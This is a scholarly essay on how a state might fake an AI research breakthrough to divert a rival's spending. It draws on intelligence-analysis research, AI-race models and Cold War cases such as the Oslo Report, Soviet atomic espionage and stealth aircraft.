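In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis described how states try to control the impressions they make. He distinguished statements and gestures, whose meaning depends on convention, from indices, which observers believe are tied to a state's real capabilities or intentions. Observers trust indices more, so a deceiver gains most from an index it can manipulate without the observer realising. Benchmark scores would have suited this purpose well until evaluators learned how much the scores depend on the test set-up.

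In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that observers fit new information into the beliefs they already hold. They also see more planning in other governments' behaviour than there is, and overlook accidents, blunders and quarrels between departments. An analyst with this habit might mistake a Chinese company's advertising for a move by the Chinese state.

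Richards Heuer, who studied cognitive bias at the CIA (*Remembering Richards J Heuer*, 2018), applied psychological research of this kind to deception. His *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) argues that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing its mind. Analysts usually meet a problem early, when the evidence is vague, and people who first see a blurred picture have trouble recognising it even after it becomes clearer. Later evidence arrives in small pieces, none of which seems important enough to overturn the first impression. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, American analysts said they had compared each day's reports with the previous day's without examining the evidence as a whole.

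Several of the habits Heuer describes would lead Country B's analysts away from the figures in the table:

- They would adjust too little. Starting from 20 percent, they might stop at 25 when the report arrived.
- They might treat the source as either reliable or worthless. Heuer found that people who accept evidence as 80 percent reliable tend to reason from it as though it were certain.
- They might never ask about the power build-up. In one experiment, people looking at a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system failed to notice when the researchers had left parts of it out.
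- They might keep believing the report after someone had disproved it. In another experiment, researchers told people that they were good or bad at spotting fake suicide notes, then admitted that the scores were invented. The impression persisted anyway.

These findings come mostly from laboratory experiments, though Heuer informally repeated several of the experiments with groups of analysts and got similar results. He acknowledges that it is hard to show that a bias caused any particular intelligence failure.

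Barton Whaley collected 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception that occurred between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases in which someone tried it, and 79 percent of the cases involved exploiting what the target already believed. The target had some warning in every case but usually explained it away.

These percentages do not prove that the deceptions worked because they exploited existing beliefs. If both figures refer to the same cases, 21 percent did not exploit existing beliefs and only 9 percent failed, so more than half of the deceptions that did not exploit existing beliefs must still have succeeded. Whaley's collection may also overstate the success rate, since historians are more likely to write about deceptions that succeeded than ones that failed.

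Heuer's main conclusion implies that Country A can most easily convince Country B that a method works if Country B already thinks so. But Country B may then be funding the method anyway, in which case the deception moves little money. Persuading Country B to shift a large sum to a method it doubts is harder. In that case, Heuer advises starting with evidence too striking to dismiss and quickly following it with more. If weaker hints come first, the target tends to miss or forget them.

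### When suspicion makes things worse

Heuer doubts that a rival that knows about these weaknesses would gain much by being more suspicious. When analysts distrust all their evidence, they fall back on what they already believed. If the deceiver is exploiting those beliefs, analysts looking for a trick will probably reject the accurate reports that contradict those beliefs.

Suspicion also produces false alarms. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but the visit was genuine. The CIA had similar trouble judging Yuri Nosenko, a defector from Soviet intelligence, because anyone who assumed he was a plant could make almost anything he said fit that theory.

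Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed plans of an attack reached the enemy beforehand. The targets believed all five fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones, so they would have done much better by reversing their judgements. But always reversing them would fail, because deceivers would soon learn to leak the truth, as Kongming did with his campfires.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result in a model where the target has an imperfect lie detector. If the detector gives many false alarms, a deceiver can gain by telling the truth, since a false alarm may lead the target to reject the true message. They also find that when the target is unsure, the deceiver has to mix truth and lies rather than send the same message every time.

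Better intelligence collection only partly solves the problem. Heuer cites research in which extra information made analysts more confident but generally no more accurate, because they interpreted it to fit their existing view. He recommends that analysts write down several explanations, including deception, and work out what evidence they would expect under each. He also advises them to give most weight to evidence that distinguishes between the explanations, and to consider what expected evidence is missing. In Country A's case, a working method should lead to better products, further experiments and researchers moving to the project. A busy data centre is weak evidence because it is consistent with both a working method and a sham.

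Testing many explanations of a large technical programme is too much for one person. For such problems Heuer suggests a counterdeception staff whose job is to develop the case that the rival is lying. He doesn't claim that this would eliminate deception. Such a staff would also have its own bias, because people whose job is to watch for something tend to overestimate how likely it is.

### The Oslo Report and the Soviet atomic files

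Governments with good reason to suspect a trick have twice received true technical secrets. In November 1939 the British legation in Oslo received an anonymous account of German weapons research, along with a component for an electronic fuse. The account described radar, guided weapons, new torpedoes and a system for directing bombers, and mentioned the rocket site at Peenemünde. The British did not know during the war that the sender was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at the German company Siemens.

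Officials at the Admiralty thought the report was a plant, partly because it seemed unlikely that one person could know so much about so many secret projects. It also contained mistakes, including a much too high figure for production of the Junkers Ju 88 bomber. Events that same month probably added to the suspicion, as German agents posing as opponents of Hitler kidnapped two British intelligence officers at Venlo in the Netherlands.

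R. V. Jones, a young physicist responsible for scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, took the report seriously. Its technical details made sense to him, and British engineers could examine the fuse component. He kept his copy and compared it with later evidence as German devices appeared. The mistakes turned out to be honest ones, made when the informant repeated what he had heard about subjects outside his field. An analyst who rejected the whole report because of the Ju 88 figure would have wrongly assumed that one error made the rest unreliable.

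Soviet leaders had similar doubts about the atomic secrets their agents sent from Britain and the United States. From 1941 these agents reported that British scientists thought a uranium bomb was feasible. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, suspected that the West was trying to draw the Soviet Union into enormous and useless spending, which is what Country A is trying to do to its rival. His suspicion was reasonable while the Soviet Union was fighting for survival.

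In March 1943 the physicist Igor Kurchatov, who was about to take charge of the Soviet project, reviewed the British material. He asked whether someone had invented it to mislead Soviet science, and noted that his country lacked the equipment to check many important parts. He concluded that it reflected real research, and attributed some conclusions he found doubtful to the British scientists rather than to deception. The material also favoured a method of separating uranium that Soviet physicists had thought less promising than the centrifuge. Kurchatov recommended adding the British method to the research plan and keeping the centrifuge, so the programme could have continued even if the material had been mistaken or deliberately misleading.

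Soviet scientists later repeated measurements and calculations, often without knowing that foreign intelligence had prompted the work. Soviet intelligence could also compare reports from different agents. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos who did not know of each other's spying, gave descriptions of the plutonium bomb that agreed in important respects. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

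### Could a state rely on disbelief?

Both cases suggest that a reputation for deception could benefit a state. If Country B knows that Country A plants false reports, it may doubt the next genuine leak. Country A might even hope that this doubt would limit the damage when its secrets get out.

In the earlier example, suppose Country B discovers that Country A has been planting reports, and now thinks a report is equally likely, at 60 percent, whether or not there is a breakthrough. A genuine leak then leaves Country B's belief in a breakthrough at 20 percent, where before it would have raised it to 33 percent. But if satellites also show a power build-up, the belief rises to 50 percent, because Country A's reputation for planting reports doesn't affect evidence that Country B can check for itself.

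The leak would make Country B more confident that there is no breakthrough only if reports were more common without a breakthrough than with one. If Country A planted so many false reports that one appeared 90 percent of the time when there was no breakthrough, a genuine leak would lower Country B's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough to 14 percent. Each false report would also give Country B another example to study, which might help it recognise the next one.

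The four rejected battle plans suggest that human analysts might overreact more than this. Those who rejected them had to decide before an attack, but Country B can wait for more evidence. Country A also cannot control who reads the leak. The Admiralty doubted the Oslo Report, but Jones still used it, and Beria's suspicions delayed the use of the atomic material but did not prevent it.

Country B's disbelief protects Country A least when the leak explains how to do something. If someone steals Country A's method for training a model more cheaply, Country B can try it, whatever it thinks of the source. Country A's reputation might delay Country B for longer if testing the method required a giant training run.

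## How a changed belief changes research spending

If Country B's analysts come to believe that Country A has a working method and a lead, Country B's leaders could still respond in several ways. They might give up on catching Country A and spend the money on something else, race harder along their own route, copy Country A's method, or switch to an approach that neither country has tried. If the method is a dead end, copying it would divert Country B's research spending, as Country A hoped. Country A would also benefit if Country B gave up, but it would be worse off if Country B raced harder.

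The response is hard to predict partly because a report of a rival's success implies both that the rival is ahead, which makes further spending less attractive, and that the goal is achievable, which makes it more attractive. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) builds on an earlier model by the economist Choi, in which firms don't know how hard a task is, so one firm's success suggests to the other that the task is easier than it feared. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has a related result about two countries that can race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or agree to pause. When both are confident that someone can build it, and neither is very afraid of a catastrophe, they race. Moderate uncertainty makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither country is sure that anyone can win. By faking a breakthrough,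 Country A would remove some of the doubt that makes a pause rational.

### When a laggard gives up

Suppose that finishing a project will cost Country B $20 billion and that success is worth $100 billion. If Country B believes it has a 40 percent chance of success, its expected gain is $40 billion, so it should continue. If a signal lowers that estimate to 15 percent, the expected gain falls to $15 billion and it should stop. Economists call this drop in effort the discouragement effect.

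Now suppose that a victory for Country A would also cost Country B $60 billion, perhaps because Country B would have to rebuild its defences. If Country B gives up, it loses $60 billion for certain. If it carries on, it pays $20 billion for a 15 percent chance of gaining $100 billion and an 85 percent chance of losing $60 billion, an average loss of $56 billion. Country B should now keep going, although its chance of winning is still only 15 percent.

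Most race models come from the study of patents, where losing is usually less dangerous than it would be for a state. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should drop out if the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead until the end. Even a follower whose chance is almost as good as the leader's will not compete unless it can jump ahead. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) analyses a two-stage race between two firms, where the leader works harder than the follower and both work harder if the follower catches up. Koubi (1998), in *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements*, finds the same pattern among states developing a new weapon.

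If these models are right, a rival spends more when it thinks the race is level than when it thinks it is hopelessly behind. Country A would therefore have to claim a very large lead to discourage Country B, and analysts check large claims most carefully. A modest exaggeration could lead Country B to spend more if it had previously thought it was comfortably ahead.

A rival's lead is also less discouraging if the loser can still benefit from the winner's research. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) points out that when research gives a firm exclusive control over its results, extra effort by the leader makes the follower's effort less effective, whereas in other kinds of contest it makes the follower's effort more effective. A claimed breakthrough would therefore discourage Country B most if it expected Country A to keep all the benefits, and least if it expected to download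 the resulting model a few months later.

In 1998 Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be the first to sequence the human genome. In response, the project brought its target date forward from 2005 to 2003 and worked much faster during 1999. Celera started as the underdog but, according to Doraszelski (2003), beat the project by completing a draft in 2000. He notes that existing patent models could not explain this. In some of them, a firm's accumulated knowledge does not affect anyone's strategy. In others, the laggard gives way to the leader, whereas Celera kept going.

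Laboratory experiments partly support the discouragement effect. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, paired people in simulated patent races and found that effort was highest when the two were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), players bid for a prize in two stages and received a signal about their opponent in between. A head start reduced later bids only once it was fairly large, and by less than the theory predicted. Players who had already spent more also tended to bid more in the second stage, although money already spent should make no difference. This tendency was stronger among players who were behind. A country with the same tendency would be hard to lure away from a research route on which it had spent heavily, but also slow to leave such a route if it was a dead end.

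Falling behind can also change how people compete. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Their choices depended much more on how the race was going than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. This is compatible with the patent experiments, since a laggard can put in less effort and still take more risks. However, the players were not governments and were competing for much smaller prizes.

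### Three models of an AI race

The best-known model of a race to develop powerful AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a fixed capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, always wins. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI works properly rather than causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, they consider another team's success as bad as a disaster.

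The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and their capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster when neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

Public knowledge is dangerous in this model because whoever has the highest score is certain to win. A follower that can see it is close behind could win by cutting safety slightly, so the leader has to cut safety too. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 80 percent, but one ahead by 0.1 chooses 20 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues also found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

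In the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), two states make the same trade-off between safety and speed, but luck also affects who wins. The state with the higher score is more likely to win, and its advantage grows with a parameter called decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and an 88 percent chance at a decisiveness of 10.

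When two states can see each other's capabilities, they may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case they plot. Below that, private knowledge is more dangerous because a weak state that can't see its rival's capabilities takes risks to keep up.

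They illustrate this with historical examples. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and provoked no such race. They explain the American response to the imaginary missile gap by arguing that the United States could not see its rival's progress and believed it was behind. These examples fit the model, but they chose the examples themselves, and other explanations could fit equally well.

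Country A could also mislead a rival about how decisive spending will be, without claiming to be ahead. It could suggest that the remaining problems are straightforward and that whoever spends most will win. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this kind of certainty mattered in the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States increased its funding drastically. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944.

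*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the think tank RAND, leaves out differences in capability. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily important tasks. In its model, two identical countries with the same information each choose between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them will build AGI. If either accelerates, both bear a shared loss from the extra danger.

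Suppose that building AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 40. If both countries are cautious, each has an even chance of being first and expects 70. If one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 70 percent and it expects 82, minus the shared cost. The dividing line is therefore a shared cost of 12:

- If the shared cost is 10, accelerating alone brings 72, so each country accelerates whatever the other does. Both end up with 60, which is worse than if they had both been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
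- If the shared cost is 20, accelerating alone brings only 62, so each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious too. But if the other accelerates, a cautious country gets 38 and an accelerating one gets 50, so it should accelerate as well.

In the second case, a false sign that Country A was accelerating could start a race that neither country wanted. Neither country gives up in this model, because the two are identical and one that accelerates always has at least an even chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which AGI may arrive in any of many rounds. Restraint is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, provided that cautious development brings large benefits in the meantime, so a fake sign that AGI was close would make restraint harder.

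Keeping a failed programme running could have a similar effect. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would prefer to stop developing a dangerous technology if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition. A data centre still running useless simulated worlds would look to Country B like a refusal to stop.

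All three AI models deal more with recklessness than with spending. In the first two, teams and states have fixed capabilities and can only trade safety for speed. In the RAND model, accelerating means shifting resources away from reducing risk. None of the models lets a country raise its total budget or choose between research methods, and none includes a false belief that one side deliberately planted in the other. Abraham and colleagues list incomplete information, differing perceptions and private firms among the things they left out.

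The level of hostility between rivals is still a rough guide to how they will respond. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and others in which a larger gap reduces risk between mild rivals but increases it between bitter ones. A claim of a big lead might therefore discourage a commercial competitor but alarm a military one.

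### Splitting a budget between two routes

Suppose that Country B must decide how much to spend on developing a new kind of AI model and how to divide the money between two routes. One route is sound, and the other is a dead end that Country A is advertising. Country B believes that exactly one is sound but doesn't know which. Spending $*x* billion on the sound route succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−*x*/100), so the first $100 billion buys a 63 percent chance of success and the next $100 billion adds only 23 percentage points.

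Let *M* be Country B's total budget in billions of dollars, *x* the amount that goes to the real route, and *r* the odds that Country B gives the real route. Odds of 1.5 mean that it thinks the real route has a 60 percent chance of being the sound one. Country B has the best split when an extra dollar would help equally on either route:

*r* × exp(−*x*/100) = exp(−(*M* − *x*)/100)

Solving for *x* gives:

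*x* = *M*/2 + 50 × ln(*r*)

Country B therefore starts from an even split and moves money towards whichever route it thinks more likely. The table shows what happens when Country A changes its beliefs, its budget or both.

| Situation | Budget ($bn) | Odds for the real route | Real route ($bn) | Dead end ($bn) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deception | 100 | 1.5 | 70 | 30 | 50% |
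| Deceived | 100 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 39% |
| Deceived and alarmed | 150 | 1 | 75 | 75 | 53% |
| Break-even | 141 | 1 | 70 | 70 | 50% |
| Strongly deceived | 100 | 0.67 | 30 | 70 | 26% |

The deception works if it changes only Country B's estimate of the odds. Country B then moves $20 billion to the dead end, and its chance of success falls by 11 percentage points. But if Country B is also alarmed enough to raise its budget to $150 billion, the real route gets more money than before, and Country A is worse off than if it had done nothing. The deception stops helping Country A once the budget rises by about 41 percent. Leakage, meaning real technical advances that reach Country B through the deception, would lower this threshold.

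In the third row, Country B spends an extra $50 billion and raises its chance of success by only about two percentage points. Country A might still be pleased with this result if it cares more about using up Country B's money than about the race, but it would have to decide which matters more before it sent the signal.

The more strongly Country B is deceived, the more alarm can raise its research budget before its spending on the real route returns to the original level. If Country B comes to think that the dead end has a 60 percent chance of being the sound route, its budget has to rise by about 81 percent to reach that point. If Country B's budget is $100 billion, Country A would have to convince it that the dead end was 73 percent likely to be sound for Country B to stop spending on the real route entirely.

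The effect also depends on the size of the original budget. If Country B starts with $300 billion and the odds fall from 1.5 to 1.0, it still moves $20 billion from one route to the other, but its chance of success falls only from 82 to 78 percent. Raising its budget by 13.5 percent would cancel the effect. In this example, misleading a rich rival achieves little because it can afford to fund both routes well.

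Research failure can change Country B's plans as much as deception does. If Country B spends $70 billion on one route and $30 billion on the other, as in the first row, and neither succeeds, the failure counts more heavily against the route that received more money. By Bayes' rule, the odds favoring that route fall from 1.5 to exactly 1, the same change that the deception caused.

The numbers depend on assumptions that nobody has tested for AI. For example, one route might cost more than the other, or Country B might suspect that neither will work. If a route succeeds only after a very large investment, splitting the money evenly could make both fail, and the deception would do far more damage than the table shows.

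### Departments and companies

The example also treats Country B as a single planner, but in reality its departments and laboratories compete for money. A foreign threat is a good argument for a larger budget, but not necessarily for the method the foreigners are using. A laboratory that already wants a new computing centre can tell ministers that Country A is ahead and that the centre is the answer. Country A's message about simulated worlds would then become a general argument for Country B to spend more. In the example, *M* would rise and *r* would hardly change, which is the worst result for Country A.

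The opposite can happen if a department in Country B already favours the dead end. The department can cite Country A's supposed success as new evidence when arguing with its colleagues, which promotes the dead end without Country A having to recruit anyone. A deceiver would therefore want to know which projects Country B's officials had recently proposed and failed to get funded.

Commercial developers' timelines and incentives can differ from those of their governments, as Kreps observes in her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A government that believed in Country A's method could offer grants for it, but could not be sure that the best laboratories would take them.

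Companies may also react more abruptly than the formula suggests. A ministry can split its money 60–40 between two routes, but a company that can afford only one large project has to choose. If its belief in the real route fell from 60 to 51 percent, it might change nothing, but if that belief then fell to 49 percent, it could move its whole budget to the dead end. An investor might also decide that Country A's companies will win the market and take the money out of AI altogether.

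Some responses hardly appear in a budget. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Longer hours increase the effort on a company's existing projects, but they don't advance work on a foreign method unless managers also reassign people to it.

### How fast money moves, and what it buys

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume fixed budgets because, they argue, such races are usually too short for a state to greatly increase its military budget. Their own examples make this doubtful. American spending on the atomic bomb rose steeply within a few years, and the United States spent over 4 percent of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966.

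The fastest reactions in these histories involved projects that already existed. The United States had a satellite programme before Sputnik, and the Human Genome Project was under way before Celera challenged it. Speeding up an existing project is easier than starting a new one because the staff, buildings and contracts are already there. This is a problem for a deceiver that wants Country B to take up an unfamiliar method. The alarm would first bring extra money for Country B's existing work, and the new programme would come later, after Country B's scientists had more time to test Country A's claim.

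Country B may also be reacting to capabilities it can't observe yet. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible to rivals only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before anyone responds. A rival that knows this has a reason to spend before it has proof, which makes it easier to deceive.

Once a large programme has started, it can outlast the belief that justified it. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The belief that Germany might succeed was an honest mistake, not the result of German deception. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the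 war. If Country B's programme were equally persistent, Country A's false signal could keep costing Country B money after Country B stopped believing it.

How much of that money Country A wastes depends on what it buys. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that large amounts of computing power and data eventually make most clever ideas obsolete. If Sutton is right, chips and power stations keep their value even when the method they were bought for fails.

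Suppose 60 percent of what Country B spends on the dead end buys chips, buildings and power that it can later use for the real route, and it ignores this when dividing its budget. Without the deception, $18 billion of the $30 billion spent on the dead end eventually serves the real route, and the chance of success is 59 percent. With the deception, $30 billion of the $50 billion does, and the chance is 55 percent. The deception now lowers Country B's chance of success by about 4 points instead of 11, and a budget rise of only 10 percent offsets the loss.

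Country B would still have lost time while its chips ran the wrong experiments. It could not recover the years its researchers spent on the dead end or the work they put into software written only for simulated worlds. A deceiver that wanted to do lasting damage would therefore look for a dead end that needed many specialists and little general-purpose equipment. Frontier AI research now relies on enormous data centres, so it has fewer such dead ends than a field in which every method needs its own machinery.

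## Weapons demonstrations meant to make the Soviet Union spend

Cold War weapons research was a field of that kind. An interceptor built to chase high-flying bombers needed its own engines, radar and specialist engineers, and much of that investment lost its value if the bombers flew low. American planners also knew that the Soviet Union feared air attack. Mahnken reports that from 1945 to the early 1960s it spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons. In later years air defence still took about 15 percent of the military budget, roughly as much as the navy. Any new way for American aircraft to reach Soviet territory was therefore likely to provoke an expensive response.

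Mahnken sorts weapons programmes by when and why a rival finds out about them. A standard programme is public from the start, and the rival gradually learns more about it from budget reports. A classified programme starts in secret, and the government decides later when to reveal it. For example, the US Air Force flew a stealthy surveillance aircraft called Tacit Blue 135 times between 1982 and 1985 but acknowledged it only in 1996.

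Selective disclosure, his third type, can include publicly demonstrating a capability that may be years from service or may never enter it. A rival usually lacks the detail to build a good countermeasure until the weapon's owner deploys it, uses it in combat or loses one. A demonstration can make deployment look closer than it is and lead the rival to start on a countermeasure early, with poor information.

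Mahnken gives criteria for when to reveal a capability and describes three categories of demonstration. Some announce a real new capability, as when an American B-52 bomber showed that it could sink an amphibious ship. "Dead ends" are bait, like Country A's simulated worlds. "Divestitures" show off something real that is losing its value, so that the rival spends money countering an old weapon while its replacement stays secret. Mahnken gives no historical case of a divestiture, but he mentions a possible Soviet dead end, the wing-in-ground-effect vehicle, which flies just above the surface. The Soviet Union periodically revealed its interest in these craft, but Mahnken doesn't say whether it meant them as bait or believed in them.

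### The MiG-25 and the bombers that never came

Mahnken's main example of a dead end is the Soviet response to American aircraft that flew very high and very fast. The Soviet Union launched two expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 surface-to-air missile, to counter aircraft such as the F-108, the A-12 and the XB-70. The United States never deployed most of these aircraft. The bombers it did deploy, the B-52 and later the B-1, relied on flying low, and the MiG-25 and SA-5 were poorly suited to stopping them.

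Country A would welcome such a result, but Mahnken gives no evidence that anyone in Washington planned it. His only source is a history of the MiG design bureau, which may explain why the Soviet Union built the interceptor but is unlikely to explain what American officials wanted. It seems more likely that the United States developed the aircraft because it expected to use them and then changed its mind. They would have been an extremely expensive lure, since the United States had to do real engineering to make them convincing.

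The episode is still useful evidence of how a rival responds. In 1984 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union needed about a decade to develop a new system. A country that takes that long has to start building defences while the threat is still being designed, and it can't easily stop if the threat is cancelled. The United States could therefore leave the Soviet Union paying for unneeded defences just by cancelling a programme. But the MiG-25 does not prove that a sham programme would have worked equally well, because the aircraft was a response to programmes that were genuine until they were cancelled.

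The B-1 bomber is a better example of a weapon intended to make the Soviet Union spend. According to Mahnken, one of the main arguments for building it, and later the B-2, was that Moscow would have to spend tremendous sums modernising its air defences. The United States developed the B-1 openly. President Jimmy Carter's administration cancelled it in 1977 after four prototypes, Ronald Reagan revived it in 1981, and the Air Force received 100 of them between 1985 and 1988. To stop the bomber, the Soviet Union needed interceptors with radar that could pick out a low-flying aircraft from above. This was not deception, because the bomber was real and did roughly what the Pentagon claimed.

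In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger claimed in his annual report to Congress that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had already forced the Soviet Union to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in strategic air defence. Congress paid for the bombers, so he had a reason to make them look like good value. The figure also doesn't show how much the Soviet Union would have spent anyway. It had spent heavily on air defence since 1945 and would probably have continued to do so without the B-1 bomber.

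### Stealth

Stealth aircraft are hard to detect because their shape and materials reduce the radar waves they send back. Westwick (2021) explains in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that the stealth programme, which began in 1974, aimed to cut the distance at which Soviet radar could detect an aircraft by a factor of ten. That distance varies with the fourth root of the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears on radar, so engineers had to reduce the cross-section by a factor of 10,000.

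On 22 August 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The announcement shocked the programme's managers. Mahnken gives two reasons for the disclosure. In a presidential election season, the Carter administration wanted to deflect criticism for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, was also about two years from deployment and would soon need a budget too large to hide.

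The F-117 became operational in October 1983, but the Pentagon did not unveil it until 10 November 1988. The Reagan administration had accused the Carter administration of playing politics with stealth before an election, so it waited until just after the 1988 election. It showed the B-2 bomber to the public twelve days later. Domestic politics therefore explains much of the timing of both disclosures, and neither Mahnken nor Westwick suggests that officials chose the dates for their effect on Soviet budgets.

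By 1980 the Soviet Union already knew that stealth existed. Westwick says it learned this within a year of the first studies, just by reading the American trade press. In June 1975 the trade magazine Aviation Week reported that the Pentagon's research agency was paying three companies to study an aircraft that could escape radar. It and other publications later reported the competition between Lockheed and Northrop, Lockheed's contract and the first test flights.

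The press continued to publish details after Brown's announcement. In May 1983 Drew Middleton's *Stealth Technology* reported in the New York Times that the Air Force planned to have 110 stealth bombers by the early 1990s, at a cost of about $30 billion. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, in *What You Don't See Is What You Get*, described Lockheed's stealth fighter while the Pentagon still refused to admit that it existed. A CIA memo of August 1988, described in the National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter*, found that Sweetman's work accounted for 40 percent of the references to the Western press in Soviet writing on stealth. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union probably understood the American programmes well and had begun one of its own.

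But the press also printed much that was wrong. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to 0.000001, a factor of five million. Detection range varies with the fourth root of cross-section, so a radar that could detect an aircraft with the larger figure at 200 miles would not detect one with the smaller figure until it was about 4 miles away. A Soviet planner could not decide what to build without knowing which figure was nearer the truth. Westwick says the CIA "did not entirely mind" the leaks for this reason. The result was closer to what Daniel and Herbig call confusion than to misdirection.

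The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) relayed a report in Aviation Week that the Pentagon and CIA had begun a disinformation programme covering 15 to 20 weapons projects. These included the stealth aircraft and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Officials told Aviation Week that the aim was to keep sensitive data from the Soviet Union. If they were right, the false information was mainly meant to protect real technology, though it could also have wasted the time of Soviet engineers who believed it.

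Mahnken writes that after the F-117 stealth aircraft was deployed, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 percent a year to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. His only source is page 194 of Westwick's 2020 book *Stealth*, and he cites no Soviet budget document. Westwick's 2021 paper discusses the Soviet reaction at some length but doesn't repeat the number.

The 8 percent figure is at least possible. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that, by American intelligence estimates, total Soviet defence spending grew by 2 percent a year between 1974 and 1985. If air defence took 15 percent of the budget and grew by 8 percent, it would have added 1.2 percentage points to total growth, and the rest of the budget would have had to grow by slightly less than 1 percent to bring the total to 2 percent. But most of those years came before the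 F-117 entered service, so the estimate is not enough to confirm the figure or rule it out.

It is harder to say why the budget rose, if it did. A rise that began soon after 1983 can't have been a response to the unveiling in 1988. It could have been a response to Brown's announcement or the press reports, or to the B-1 and American cruise missiles, which the Soviet Union knew much more about.

Soviet spending probably bought little protection against stealth. In August 1985, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least another decade. The agencies had unusually good information, partly because Adolf Tolkachev, a senior engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. Most deceivers would have no such way to check how a rival was responding. But stealth imposed any costs it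 did because it worked, so it doesn't show that Country A could impose costs with simulated worlds that failed.

The Soviet reaction also surprised the Americans. Soviet military theorists predicted that stealth and precision-guided weapons together would revolutionise warfare, and American analysts recognised the full implications only after studying the Soviet response. Westwick treats this as an unintended consequence.

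### The Homing Overlay Experiment

Officials did plan to fake the result of one American weapons test, the Homing Overlay Experiment. This Army project was meant to destroy a ballistic missile's warhead by flying an interceptor into it. Earlier interceptors carried nuclear explosives because they could not get close enough to use anything smaller. The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an official history in an Army missile defence magazine, describes how the new interceptor worked. A target took off from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, and about 20 minutes later the interceptor left Meck Island, in the Pacific, 4,500 miles away. Above the atmosphere, the interceptor's infrared sensor searched for the target while its computer picked out the real one from the objects in view. Just before impact, the interceptor opened a 13-foot net of metal spokes to make a collision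 more likely.

The Army ran four tests in 1983 and 1984. The first three failed, which Mahnken attributes to mechanical problems. In the fourth, on 10 June 1984, the interceptor struck the target at a combined speed of more than four miles a second.

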